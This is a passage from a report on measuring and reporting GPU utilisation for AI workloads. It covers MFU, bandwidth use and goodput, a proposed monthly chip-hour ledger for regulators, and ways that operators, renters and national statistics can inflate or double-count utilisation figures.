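The numbers in *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) show how much longer a chip can spend reading memory than doing arithmetic in the second phase. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. To generate one token for one user, the chip has to read the whole model from memory and do about two operations per parameter. An A100 can read 2,039 gigabytes a second, so the reading takes about 7 milliseconds. It can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so the arithmetic takes less than 0.05 milliseconds. The chip can therefore produce about 145 tokens a second, and its MFU is around 0.7% even though it is using all its memory bandwidth.

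Serving many users together keeps the chip's arithmetic units busier, because the chip reads the weights once for the whole batch. But it also has to read a separate key-value cache for each conversation, and batching doesn't reduce those reads. Live services also can't build very large batches, because users are waiting for responses. According to *Human-Less LLM Serving*, interactive services typically aim for 50 to 100 milliseconds per token, and at a target of 100 the arithmetic units are idle for over 90% of each generation step.

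*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) gives the exact relation between the two limits:

MFU ÷ memory-bandwidth use = operations the work does per byte ÷ operations the chip can do per byte

In its example, generation for 64 requests at once does about 11 operations for each byte it reads, and the chip, an Nvidia H20, can do 74. When the work uses 80% of the memory bandwidth, its MFU is therefore 12%. An A100 can do about 153 operations per byte, so the same work using 80% of that chip's bandwidth would have an MFU of 6%. The drop would not reflect how well the operator runs the service. The paper's rule is to report the measure for whichever resource limits the work, which is bandwidth when memory limits generation and MFU for processing prompts.

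Reports of memory bandwidth use should include the highest value the measure can reach in practice. Nvidia's memory counter records the share of cycles in which data moved, and its documentation puts the practical maximum at about 80%. *SLIM* (2026) measured how much data a 7-billion-parameter model read while generating text and found an average close to 80% of the available bandwidth, with peaks near 100%. A reading of 80% may therefore mean that bandwidth is fully used on Nvidia's scale but only nearly fully used on the scale in *SLIM*.

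High bandwidth use isn't proof of efficiency, either. The A100 that serves one user at a time uses almost all of its memory bandwidth, and so does one that serves dozens of users with each read. To tell them apart, a verifier would also need the number of tokens produced per chip-hour. Low bandwidth use doesn't always mean that a chip had no work. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested single-request generation on several GPUs and found that the H100 used the smallest share of its peak bandwidth. The server's CPU can take up part of each step starting work on the GPU, and neither bandwidth use nor MFU would identify this as the cause.

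### Work that the job keeps

A training job can run at a high MFU and then lose an hour of progress when a server fails. Goodput is the share of elapsed time spent on steps that survive in the finished model. The developer Reflection uses this definition in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a pre-training run of 21.9 days on 6,144 GB300 GPUs. Goodput was 77.0% over the whole run and 92.3% in the last 3.4 days, after engineers restarted the job with a set of fixes.

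The run recovered from interruptions 103 times, about five times a day. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach its first new step, which lowered goodput. The chips then took another 34 minutes to return to 90% of their usual speed. Reflection counts this slower period against MFU instead, because the job kept the progress it made during that time. MFU was 21% in steady running and 18% averaged over all steps. Multiplying 18% by the 77.0% goodput suggests that about 14% of the arithmetic the chips could theoretically have done over those three weeks went into the finished model.

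Even the 77.0% depends on which days are counted. Reflection included the 1.7 days, out of 21.9, that the cluster spent on other purposes. Without them, the goodput would have been about 83%.

Google splits the same idea into three factors that are multiplied. Scheduling goodput is the share of fleet time in which a job has all the chips it needs at once. A job that needs 256 chips and holds 255 raises the allocation rate but adds nothing to scheduling goodput. Runtime goodput is the share of that time spent on progress the job saves, and program goodput is the ideal running time divided by the actual one. If the three were 95%, 80% and 40%, the overall figure would be about 30%. Wongpanich and colleagues report that scheduling goodput exceeded 95% for jobs of every size, so on their evidence most of the loss in Google's fleet occurred after jobs had received all their chips.

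Goodput is poorly suited to live inference, because answering requests does not move a model closer to completion. The nearest equivalent is the share of requests that the service answers correctly and within its target time.

### Power as a rough guide

Power share is the average power a chip draws divided by its rated maximum. An operator can calculate it without knowing anything about the software. The average power is the energy used between two readings of an energy counter, such as AMD's, divided by the time between them. When arithmetic limits the speed of training, power should broadly rise with MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) covers only this case, on the grounds that the relationship is unlikely to be simple when memory is the limit. Moving data also takes power, so a chip generating text can draw a lot of power while its MFU is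 below 10%.

Power use also doesn't distinguish progress from waste, because a training step that the job later has to repeat uses the same electricity as one it keeps. *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* (Cawley, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that as little as 60% of the power in AI data centres goes to AI work and that failures and restarts consume 10%. Nvidia sells products to such data centres, so it has an interest in how large the problem appears.

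### What operators have measured

Recent utilisation figures for training are mostly well below the 40% that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends as a target. Italy's *EngGPT2* (2026), trained on up to 512 A100s, achieved 21% of peak in pre-training and less in every later stage. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) describes a training system that averaged 32.9% in tests on 128 to 12,288 GPUs.

| Work | Value | Measure |
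|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 6,144 GB300s (*Beam Model Technical Report*) | 21%, or 18% with restarts | MFU |
| The same run | 77.0% | Goodput |
| Later training on longer texts, 32K and 512K tokens (same report) | 13.7% and 7.7% | Median MFU |
| Pre-training on up to 512 A100s (*EngGPT2*) | 21% | Share of peak arithmetic |
| Fine-tuning and alignment of the same model | Well below 10% | MFU |
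| Tests on 128 to 12,288 GPUs (*BaGuaLu-2*) | 32.9% | MFU, average over cluster sizes |
| Nvidia's internal clusters over two weeks (Pedersen and colleagues) | About 20% | MFU, training only |
| 608 training jobs on H100s (same paper) | 25.1% | MFU, average over jobs |

Useful work per chip rose between these two results, even though the utilisation percentage fell. The trillion-parameter test in 2022 reached 56.3% on A100s, which is about 176 trillion operations per second for each chip. Reflection's 21% on much faster chips is about 470 trillion, or 2.7 times as much.

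Differences between figures in the same report can also mislead. Reflection's formula leaves out the computation used for attention, which was only about 2% of the total in pre-training but takes a growing share as texts get longer. Some of the fall from 13.7% to 7.7% may therefore come from this omission. The company warns against treating such differences as differences in efficiency until the figures are calculated the same way.

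The Nvidia average has limited coverage because only about 20% of the workloads in those clusters reported an MFU. Errors can also cancel out in an average. Across the 608 jobs, mean MFU was 25.1% and the mean counter-based estimate was 25.0%, but for a typical job the two differed by about six percentage points.

Operators publish far less about the utilisation of their serving fleets. Wongpanich and colleagues compare training, live serving and bulk inference at Google and find that training tends to have the higher runtime goodput, but they show only trends and withhold the values as proprietary. Alibaba published only allocation rates, for a mixture of work. Ant Group's estimate of how much GPU time it could lend out comes closer, but it covers spare time rather than the load on chips in use. *SLIM*'s 80% bandwidth figure comes from a test bench with a constant supply of requests.

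Surveys fill some of this gap, but their evidence is much weaker. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 81% of the enterprises running AI in production said in September that the GPUs they use sit idle at least half the time. This is a share of enterprises, not of GPUs, and a firm with eight GPUs counts as much as one with 8,000. The whole survey had 102 respondents, including consultants who answered for organisations they serve. The result was at least stable from July to September, ranging from 77% to 81% according to 机器之心's *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026), a Chinese summary of the surveys. It adds that some of the idle capacity may be a deliberate reserve.

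The ambiguity of "idle" is a bigger problem than the sample. One respondent may have meant GPUs with no job, another GPUs that showed 0% on a dashboard, and a third GPUs that held a model but received few requests. In the 10,000-chip example, GPUs would be idle for 10% of installed hours by the first definition and 20% by the second. A respondent who counted all unused arithmetic capacity as idle would say 68%, and could truthfully have given the same answer as the 81%.

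### A measure for each workload

For pre-training and fine-tuning, MFU and goodput should be reported together, because MFU measures how fast the job ran and goodput measures how much of the run made useful progress. The report should state the formula, the precision and whether MFU includes slow periods after restarts. Counter-based estimates are a useful cross-check because the errors Nvidia found in its software would not have affected them.

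Reinforcement learning needs two sets of figures, one for the chips that update the model and one for the chips that generate rollouts. *ThunderSync* (2026) reports an MFU for only the first group, including the time those chips spend waiting for rollouts. That is reasonable for comparing training methods, which is the paper's purpose, but a regulator could easily mistake it for the MFU of the whole job. In Reflection's main reinforcement learning run, on about 10,500 GPUs, inference chips outnumbered training chips by between 3.9 and 5.4 to one, so an MFU of this kind would have covered only 16% to 20% of the chips. Utilisation of the inference chips should be reported in the same way as for other inference workloads.

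For inference, MFU suits prompt processing and memory-bandwidth use suits generation. Operators should report tokens per chip-hour alongside either measure. For a live service, they should also report the target response time, because a stricter target forces smaller batches. In batch inference no user is waiting, so persistently low figures for both MFU and memory-bandwidth use do suggest waste. For chips in reserve, the only sensible figures are how many there are and how often the operator calls on them, because chips with high utilisation are no longer in reserve.

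Some purposes, such as energy planning and checks on fair access, need no measure of arithmetic at all.

A single utilisation percentage for the whole fleet can mislead even if every input is correct, because it changes with the mix of work. Suppose 6,000 chips train models at 35% MFU and 4,000 serve users at 8%. The fleet average is 24.2%. If the operator moves 1,000 chips from training to serving, and the MFU of each kind of work stays the same, the average drops to 21.5%. A regulator would see a fall in efficiency when the operator had only reassigned chips, and an operator could raise the figure by serving fewer users.

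## Writing the workload and tenant categories

A regulator needs to know a fleet's mix of work to interpret its average utilisation. But two operators with identical clusters could report very different mixes unless the rule defines each category and says in advance how to classify ambiguous cases.

### Who reports, and how often

The size threshold should follow from the purpose. If a regulator wants reports from every operator that could train a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, it can work backwards from the length of a large training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, puts the usual length at two to four months. At 40% of peak performance, about 2,400 H100s can complete 10^25 operations in 120 days. The American proposal of 2024 would have started at roughly 100,000 H100s, so an operator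 just below that line could have reached 10^25 operations in three days without reporting its cluster. Erben and colleagues would raise the EU threshold to 10^26 because they think the current one captures too many models. The reporting line would then be about 24,000 H100s.

The rule should state the threshold as peak operations per second at 16-bit precision (2.4 × 10^18 for 2,400 H100s), so that operators with mixed fleets can add up the capacity of their different chips. It should also apply to all the computing capacity an operator controls, since Meta trained Llama 4 across several buildings and a threshold for each building might have missed the cluster. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, also treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer. Otherwise partners could build one model together while each stayed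 below the threshold.

Casper and colleagues also recommend separate triggers for cost and compute, because a company that buys queries to someone else's model may know what it paid but not how many operations the queries used. In a cluster rule, the cost trigger could be the price of renting 2,400 chips for a year. Both thresholds will go out of date, so Casper and colleagues want regulators to revisit them every three to six months.

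Monthly totals suit most purposes. A six-week pause in pre-training would cover at least 21 days of one calendar month and cut that month's pre-training hours by about two thirds or more. If the same pause straddled two quarters, each quarterly total might fall by only 23%. Weekly totals would show at least five whole weeks at zero, but they would also reveal more about the scheduler. The operator could file monthly totals and keep weekly totals in case the regulator asks for them.

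Monthly totals are still reported only after the computing has been done. For large training runs, Erben and colleagues propose a first notice when the developer commits its chips, a fuller one when training ends and a last one when the model is final. They put the commitment between a few days and four weeks before the run begins.

### A ledger that has to add up

The core of the report is a capacity ledger, an account that puts every installed chip-hour in exactly one category. The operator with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours to place in its 30-day month:

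| Category | Chip-hours (millions) | Share of allocated hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2.40 | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement learning and other post-training | 1.08 | 16.7% |
| Live inference | 2.16 | 33.3% |
| Batch inference | 0.60 | 9.3% |
| Experiments and evaluation | 0.24 | 3.7% |
| Available but unallocated | 0.36 | – |
| Unavailable | 0.36 | – |
| Total | 7.20 | 100% (of 6.48) |

The fixed total is the main safeguard, because any hours the operator takes out of one line must appear in another. For this to work, the rule must also define "installed". A chip should count from the first day it could run a job until the operator retires it, including any time when it is broken. If the operator could leave out unavailable hours, its allocation rate would rise from 90% to 94.7% without it running any more jobs.

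To place an hour, the operator applies these tests in order and stops at the first that fits:

1. The chip could not run a job because of a fault, maintenance or a lack of power: unavailable.
2. No job held the chip: available but unallocated.
3. The job tested a model, or trained one whose weights the operator did not intend to keep: experiments and evaluation.
4. The job changed the weights of a model that the operator did intend to keep, or generated rollouts for it: pre-training or post-training.
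5. The job ran a model for a service with a target response time: live inference.
6. The job ran a model and could wait in a queue: batch inference.

The third test depends on intent, so the operator should record the category when the job starts. If it waited until the job ended, it would be tempted to call every failed run an experiment. A pre-training run abandoned after three weeks stays in pre-training. If the operator later builds on the weights from an experiment, it should move that experiment's hours to training and file a correction. Experiments also need a sub-line for jobs that change weights. If all 0.24 million experiment hours were small training runs, training in the broad sense would make up 57.4% of allocated hours instead of 53.7%.

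The boundary between pre-training and post-training needs to be defined by training method, because developers increasingly update existing models. One option is to count any training that teaches a model to predict general text or other raw data as pre-training, even if the model already exists. Post-training would then cover learning from scores, worked examples or preferences. Under this definition, a developer that had promised to pause pre-training couldn't train last year's model on a trillion new words and report the work as post-training.

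A job keeps its category even if it goes badly. A training step that the job later repeats still counts as training, and so do the hours of an evicted training task, even if nobody paid for them. A deployed model that receives no requests counts as live inference because a job holds the chip, but the operator should show those hours on a standby sub-line.

### Where training ends and inference begins

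Generating rollouts took 0.72 million of the 1.08 million post-training hours. The operator could truthfully report the month as mostly training or mostly inference, depending on how it classifies those rollout hours. Counting them as training puts training at 53.7% of allocated hours and inference at 42.6%, while counting them as inference reverses the two figures.

Erben and colleagues offer a good test for this case. A computation counts towards a model's training total if it directly updates the model's weights or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Rollouts meet the second condition because the developer uses the model's latest attempts to decide how to update it next.

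One example is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move in self-play took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11. A count that left out self-play would have missed more than 99% of the computation. The ledger should therefore keep rollouts in post-training but show them on a separate sub-line, so that readers who want to know how many chips were generating text can add them to inference.

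Synthetic data, meaning text or other material that one model produces for training another, is harder to categorise. The chips do the same work as in a rollout, but the output can be stored for a year and used to train several models. Casper and colleagues would attribute the computation used to generate it to the new model. Erben and colleagues would mostly leave this computation out because the data is reusable, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals count it. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models include it unless the data is publicly accessible. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the computation for all 100.

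These disagreements come from a wider dispute about how much a count should include. Casper and colleagues set out seven principles for counting a model's cost and compute. Developers should count all the money and compute that went into the project, except for resources that others made openly available and work that only reduces risks to society. They may use reasonable estimates but must file an itemised report. The other two principles are the separate triggers and the regular updates.

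Casper and colleagues argue for a broad count because developers will exploit a narrow one. They point out that DeepSeek's reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model left out the cost of R1, the stronger model used to train V3. Erben and colleagues give practical reasons for a narrower count. They doubt that anyone can determine how much of a teacher model's training ended up in its student model, and they regard abandoned experiments as contributing more to general knowledge than to any one model.

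| Activity | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating non-public synthetic data | Count | Mostly leave out | Count, including rejected samples |
| Experiments and discarded versions | Count | Leave out | Leave out exploratory research |
| Training a teacher model | Count, unless it was free and open | Leave out, but count its output for the pupil | Leave out |
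| Safety-only training | May leave out | Count | Count |

This dispute matters less with a fleet ledger. If a developer excludes an activity from one model's total, the ledger still records the hours on some line, and a regulator can add up whichever lines its own law counts. For synthetic data, the operator can enter the hours as batch inference and tag them as producing training data. It chooses the tag from the job's purpose at the start, so it doesn't have to trace which samples reached which model. If 0.40 million of the 0.60 million batch hours carried the tag, training and its data together would take 59.9% of allocated hours.

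Some allowances that work for model thresholds are too loose for a ledger. The Commission accepts estimates of a model's training compute within 30%. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20% of the total. That is sensible when the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart. But 20% of this operator's training hours is about 0.70 million hours, more than its entire batch inference line. The scheduler also records chip-hours directly, so there is little reason to accept a wide margin on the main categories.

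A workload category can matter even if it uses few chip-hours. Erben and colleagues calculate that one round of preference tuning, which teaches a model to favour better answers, took about 5 × 10^20 operations for the open model Tülu 405B, compared with 4 × 10^25 for its original training. Such techniques would barely show up in a count of chip-hours, but Erben and colleagues note that they can greatly improve particular abilities.

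### Internal, external and the operator's own products

The ledger needs a second division, by tenant. In this month, customers' calls through the API (the interface that lets their software query the model) took 1.20 million of the live inference hours. The operator's consumer products took 0.72 million and its staff 0.24 million. All the training, batch work and experiments were the operator's own.

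API customers are clearly external and staff are clearly internal, but consumer products could go either way. The people typing into a chatbot are outsiders, while the product belongs to the operator and may compete with products that API customers have built. The external share of allocated hours is 18.5% if consumer products count as internal and 29.6% if they count as external. An investor might prefer the second figure, since subscribers pay. A competition authority would want the first, because it needs to see how much capacity the operator keeps for products of its own. The rule should give consumer products a separate line and forbid a single "external" percentage that doesn't state where they went:

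| Tenant | Chip-hours (millions) | Share of allocated hours |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's internal work | 4.56 | 70.4% |
| Operator's own products | 0.72 | 11.1% |
| External customers | 1.20 | 18.5% |

When there is a chain of customers, the tenant should be the party that holds the account with whoever files the report. If a bank queries a model that a developer runs on rented chips, the cloud provider names the developer as its tenant, and the developer names the bank. The bank's employees don't appear in either report.

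Staff use accounts for only 0.24 million hours, but it matters more than its size because researchers who use a model to write code or plan experiments are using inference to build the next model. These hours belong under live inference, with the operator as tenant and a tag for AI research. The operator can assign the tag by account or team, without reading prompts. If an engineer uses one account for both research and products, the whole account should carry the tag unless the operator has records that separate the two. A coding agent that runs on the live service while its user sleeps also counts as live inference, because it uses capacity that the operator reserves for quick answers.

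A regulator could use these tags to check compliance with a cap on AI research. If half the staff hours were for research, the research total would be 4.24 million hours: 3.48 million of training, 0.24 million of experiments, 0.40 million of synthetic data and 0.12 million of staff use. That is 65.4% of allocated hours, compared with 53.7% for the training lines alone.

### Chips that do several things at once

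One copy of a model can serve API customers, chatbot users and staff in the same batch, so no chip belongs to any one of them. The operator has to divide the hours by some measure of use, and the choice can change the answer a great deal. Suppose a pool of chips handles this traffic in a month:

| Tenant | Input tokens (millions) | Output tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| API customers | 900 | 100 |
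| Consumer product | 100 | 300 |

API customers account for 71% of all tokens but only 25% of output tokens. Neither share measures chip time well, because a chip processes input tokens much faster than it generates output tokens. If the operator's tests show that each output token occupies the chip for five times as long as an input token, API customers used 47% of the pool. The rule should require the operator to base its weights on such tests, state them in the report and keep them for a year unless it changes the model or the chips. The operator can divide the time the pool spends waiting for requests in the same proportions.

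When several programs run on one GPU at once, operators can't measure utilisation separately for each, as Erben and colleagues note. It is better to divide each chip-hour in proportion to the time slices or fixed shares that the scheduler granted, and to note that the division is an estimate, than to dedicate chips to each kind of work. Dedicated chips would solve the measurement problem but undo the savings from sharing. The parts must still add up to one chip-hour.

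Chips that switch roles one after another are easier, however often they switch. The Commission's guidelines have developers calculate compute separately for each period with a constant number of chips and then add the results. The same method works for the ledger:

chip-hours in a category = sum of (chips × hours) over every period in that category

A server with eight chips might spend 25 minutes of an hour on live inference, 20 on rollouts and 15 on batch work. Its eight chip-hours would then divide into 3.33, 2.67 and 2.00. If the operator instead assigned each hour to its longest use, it would report all eight as live inference and omit the rollouts and batch work. The rule should therefore require start and stop times, not hourly labels. Loading time counts towards the job that is about to run. On Ant Group's platform, each GPU went back to its live service about 99 times a day and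 took about four seconds to wake, so this loading would take up less than 0.5% of the day.

### What goes on the form

The monthly report can be short:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Operator and period | Legal entity, its role (owner, cloud provider or developer) and the month |
| Installed chips | Number by chip model and site, with the dates of additions and retirements |
| Capacity ledger | Chip-hours in each of the seven categories, by chip model |
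| Tenants | Allocated hours for internal work, own products and external customers, within each category |
| Sub-lines and tags | Rollouts, synthetic data, staff research, standby and experiments that changed weights |
| Utilisation | The measure that suits each workload, with its formula |
| Rented capacity | Chip-hours received from or delivered to each other company |
| Methods | Estimates, token weights, corrections and any change of definition |

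The methods field corresponds to the itemised report that Casper and colleagues want, in which developers justify their estimates and exemptions so that an auditor can examine them. Without this field, a regulator who saw the external share rise from 18.5% to 29.6% couldn't tell whether the operator had served more customers or moved its consumer products to a different line. When a definition changes, the operator should recalculate the figures for at least the previous 12 months.

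The operator reports totals on the form because the raw records would be unmanageable. Erben and colleagues estimate that hardware in a 100,000-GPU cluster fails about every 30 minutes, and they suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log for each chip. The operator still has to keep the logs because an auditor can't check the totals without them.

A regulator that also needs the number of operations can calculate it from the chip-hours in the ledger. The Commission's count excludes forward passes that a developer repeats to save memory. MFU excludes them too, so it is the right multiplier for a legal total. Erben and colleagues recommend a second estimate from the model's size and the number of training tokens. Across 23 models, they found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so a regulator would have reason to question a much wider gap.

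### When one company owns the chips and another runs the work

In the cases so far, a single operator has held all the information, but when Anthropic rents SpaceX's chips, the two companies hold different parts of it. Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* (May 2026) that it would use all the capacity at the Colossus 1 site, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and that this would directly improve capacity for Claude subscribers. This suggests live inference, but the announcement only gives the intended use and doesn't record how the chips were later used.

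The newsletter article *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. In June, SpaceX described a larger deal for about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, at $1.25 billion a month. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's May filing, in which the company said it was training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 while renting capacity to others. The power bill for that site would therefore cover both SpaceX's work and Anthropic's.

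Each company could fill in only some of the fields:

| Information | SpaceX, as owner | Anthropic, as tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Installed and broken chips | Whole site | Only the chips it rents |
| Chip-hours rented to Anthropic | Delivered | Received |
| Training and inference on those chips | At best a rough estimate | Full breakdown |
| Anthropic's customers | No | Yes |
| Grok training | Yes | No |

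SpaceX could base its estimate on data that cloud providers already collect for billing and performance. Erben and colleagues suggest that the use of tens of thousands of chips on one fast network for a long period would be evidence of a large training run. But a tenant could use the same arrangement for reinforcement learning, with most of the chips generating rollouts, and only the tenant's job records would show how the chips were divided between training and generating rollouts.

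Whoever starts the jobs should therefore report the workload categories, and whoever owns the chips should report how many it installed, how many were broken and how many hours it delivered to each tenant. In a 30-day month, 325,000 GPUs provide 234 million chip-hours. SpaceX would enter up to 234 million as delivered to Anthropic, and Anthropic would enter the same number as received and divide it between its workload categories. The regulator can then compare the two entries, but it must count the hours only once, because adding both companies' ledgers together would give up to 468 million.

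Idle time needs the same treatment. SpaceX could correctly report every rented chip as allocated even though Anthropic's scheduler had left 5% of them without a job. The 11.7 million hours those chips sat idle would appear as unallocated only in Anthropic's ledger, so whether a chip counts as allocated has to depend on the last scheduler in the chain.

The regulator needs both companies to use the same names so that it can match the entries. SpaceX's report for the third quarter of 2026 doesn't mention Anthropic, but it attributes 34.5% of revenue to a "Customer B", which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors finds the link sound but not certain. A common identifier for each company in the version sent to the regulator would remove the doubt.

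Payments are a poor substitute for chip counts. The June terms work out at about $5.34 per GPU-hour. By October the agreed price at full delivery had risen to about $3.1 billion a month, which would rent about 806,000 GPUs at the June rate. That estimate could be wrong, because newer chips may cost more and the companies may have agreed a different rate. The terms also change quickly. Either side could have left the June agreements by early November, but the earliest exit under the October ones is in April 2027. An annual register of who rents what could therefore be wrong for most of the year, so the rented-capacity field belongs in the monthly report.

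A rule that applied only to chip owners would miss much of what Anthropic does. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) contrasts the company's spending on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with the value of leases it had signed but not yet started. Forlini reports that even in the data centres Anthropic calls its own, partners will provide the buildings and power, manage the sites and lease the compute to Anthropic. These partners could report the hardware in detail while knowing little about the models running on it.

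### Work spread across several providers

Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and uses its own software to choose which work runs on which provider's chips. Spreading work like this is ordinary business practice that lowers costs and reduces dependence on one supplier. But a rule that relies on providers alone could miss a very large user of chips that rents a modest amount from each of several companies, since each provider sees only its own part.

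A developer should have to add up its chip-hours across all its providers and apply the threshold to the total. Providers should report their tenants under the common identifiers, with a much lower size threshold than the one for a full ledger, so that the regulator can calculate the total independently. Casper and colleagues' definition of a developer also helps, because it groups formal partners together even when the chips are under several names.

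Part of the gap would remain. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where an EU regulator would need other governments' cooperation to get the providers' figures. If a developer rents chips in countries that don't share their reports, the providers' total is a minimum, and the regulator has only the developer's own ledger for the rest.

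## Finding accounting choices that distort the totals

An operator can keep an accurate ledger and still publish a misleading percentage, for example by dividing by the wrong total, picking a convenient period or counting hours that another company also reports. The operator usually has a second figure that would expose the problem, so a rule can require it to report both figures.

### Chips missing from the denominator

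The operator with 10,000 chips allocated 6.48 million chip-hours, which is 90% of the installed total but 94.7% of the 6.84 million in which the chips were fit to run. The higher figure fairly measures how well the scheduler filled the working chips, but it is misleading as a measure of the whole fleet because broken chips don't lower it. If faults doubled to 0.72 million hours and the scheduler still filled 94.7% of the rest, the percentage would stay the same while allocated hours fell to 6.14 million. A verifier can catch this by checking that the denominator equals the number of installed chips multiplied by the hours in the month.

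Chips that have never had power need a separate check. The ledger counts a chip from the first day it could run a job, so it omits delivered chips that are still waiting for a grid connection. If this operator had 2,000 such chips, it would have allocated 75% of the hardware it had bought. The form should list delivered but unpowered chips on a line below the ledger, so that a verifier can compare them with purchase records.

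CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, keeps a similar distinction in its figures for investors. "Active" power supplies its running data centres, while "contracted" power includes sites it expects to open over several years. The figures for the end of 2024 come from annual report text reproduced in invest24's *CoreWeave*, those for the end of 2025 from CoreWeave's own results, and the latest from MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026):

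| Date | Active power | Contracted power | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 360 MW | 1.3 GW | 28% |
| End of 2025 | 850 MW | 3.1 GW | 27% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1 GW | 3.5 GW | 29% |

At the end of 2024, the company ran just over 250,000 GPUs. A reader who scaled that number up to the company's contracted power would think it had about 900,000.

### Racked, reserved and working

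A customer that reserves chips may not run anything on them. According to the same annual report text, the vast majority of CoreWeave's revenue came from take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. Suppose a customer reserves 1,000 chips for a 30-day month and its jobs occupy them for 432,000 of the 720,000 chip-hours. The provider can correctly say that it sold 100% of those hours, but jobs occupied only 60% of them. The customer's ledger would show the gap. If the customer doesn't file one, the provider can compare its sales with the device-busy rate.

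China's public computing centres are a well-documented case of underused capacity. Malay Mail (2025) carried a Reuters report that a building boom backed by local governments had produced a glut, and that the state planner was assessing the whole sector. A year later, the industry ministry announced a national figure of 71.4%, which Zhou and Tang (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*, give as the 上架率, the share of racks that have equipment in them. In English, CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls it the "rack utilization rate", but Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) calls it the "overall utilization rate" of computing facilities, which a reader could easily take to mean that the chips are busy 71.4% of the time.

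Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) lists five meanings of utilisation in the Chinese industry. They are whether racks hold equipment, whether the machines stay switched on, how heavily the GPUs are loaded, how much training time survives waiting and failures, and whether the capacity earns money. Measuring chip-hours gives a much lower figure than measuring the share of racks that hold equipment. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, counted about 3.8 billion chip-hours supplied for AI in 2025 and 1.4 billion used, or 36.8%.

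Multiplying 71.4% by 36.8% would not give a share of total capacity, because the first figure covers all kinds of data centre and the second already excludes empty racks, which supply no chip-hours. Multiplying makes more sense when both figures describe the same sites. Guo (2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, reports that China's largest AI centres generally have more than 70% of their racks filled, with server utilisation between 25% and 40%. If exactly 70% of the racks were filled, between 17.5% and 28% of the sites' full capacity would be in use.

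Guo also contrasts China's 36.8% with an expected vacancy rate of 1% in North American data centres. But vacancy measures only space without a tenant, and a fully leased data centre could still be full of idle chips. The closest Chinese figure is therefore the 28.6% of racks that stand empty.

Another common estimate of China's average GPU utilisation is about 30%, and Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) treats the 36.8% figure as independent support for it. The article quotes Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud, who gets 30% by multiplying an efficiency factor of 0.6 (how fast the GPUs run) by a load factor of 0.5 (how full they are). Only the load factor resembles a share of chip-hours, and at 50% it is well above 36.8%. The two estimates therefore agree less than they appear to, though both suggest that much capacity is wasted.

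### Averages that hide the peak

A live service has 4,000 chips. It needs 3,900 of them for the busier half of the day and 1,900 for the other half, so on average it uses 2,900, or 72.5%. Renting out the other 1,100 all day would leave the service 1,000 chips short for twelve hours, but a competition authority might conclude from the average that the operator could spare them. An operator that wanted to look busy could instead report only its peak-hour utilisation of 97.5%.

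Reporting the highest and lowest hours of the month alongside the average reveals swings in demand that the average hides. Such swings are common. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, describes capacity that is tight at peak hours and idle off-peak, with no time-of-day pricing to even out demand.

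Averages over many sites can also hide large differences between them. Huxiu reports that Alibaba's chief executive told investors that almost no cards in its cloud servers were idle, while more than half of China's 500 or so AI computing centres stood empty. Economic Daily's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026) adds that one leading model company had stopped taking new subscribers because it was near capacity. The national figure of 36.8% describes neither group well, so a regulator should look at the spread between sites before concluding that there is a surplus.

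The choice of reporting period can also make results look better than they were. Reflection's goodput was 92.3% over the last 3.4 days of its pre-training run and 77.0% over the whole run. The company published both figures, but an operator free to choose its dates could have published only the higher one. A rule can prevent this by setting the calendar month as the reporting period and requiring every hour in it to count. If the rule used a snapshot on the last day instead, an operator could improve its figure by starting jobs the night before.

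### Hours that two companies both report

Renting creates a risk of double counting, and the risk grows with each extra link in the chain. Imagine that an owner has 10,000 chips and rents 6,000 of them to a cloud company, which rents 4,000 of those to an AI developer. Each company can truthfully describe its capacity for the month:

| Company | Capacity it can claim (million chip-hours) | Rented out | Kept for its own use |
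|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 7.20 | 4.32 | 2.88 |
| Cloud company | 4.32 | 2.88 | 1.44 |
| Developer | 2.88 | 0 | 2.88 |
| Total | 14.40 | 7.20 | 7.20 |

Adding up the capacity claims gives twice the hours that exist. The regulator should calculate each company's own use instead:

own use = installed chip-hours + chip-hours received − chip-hours delivered

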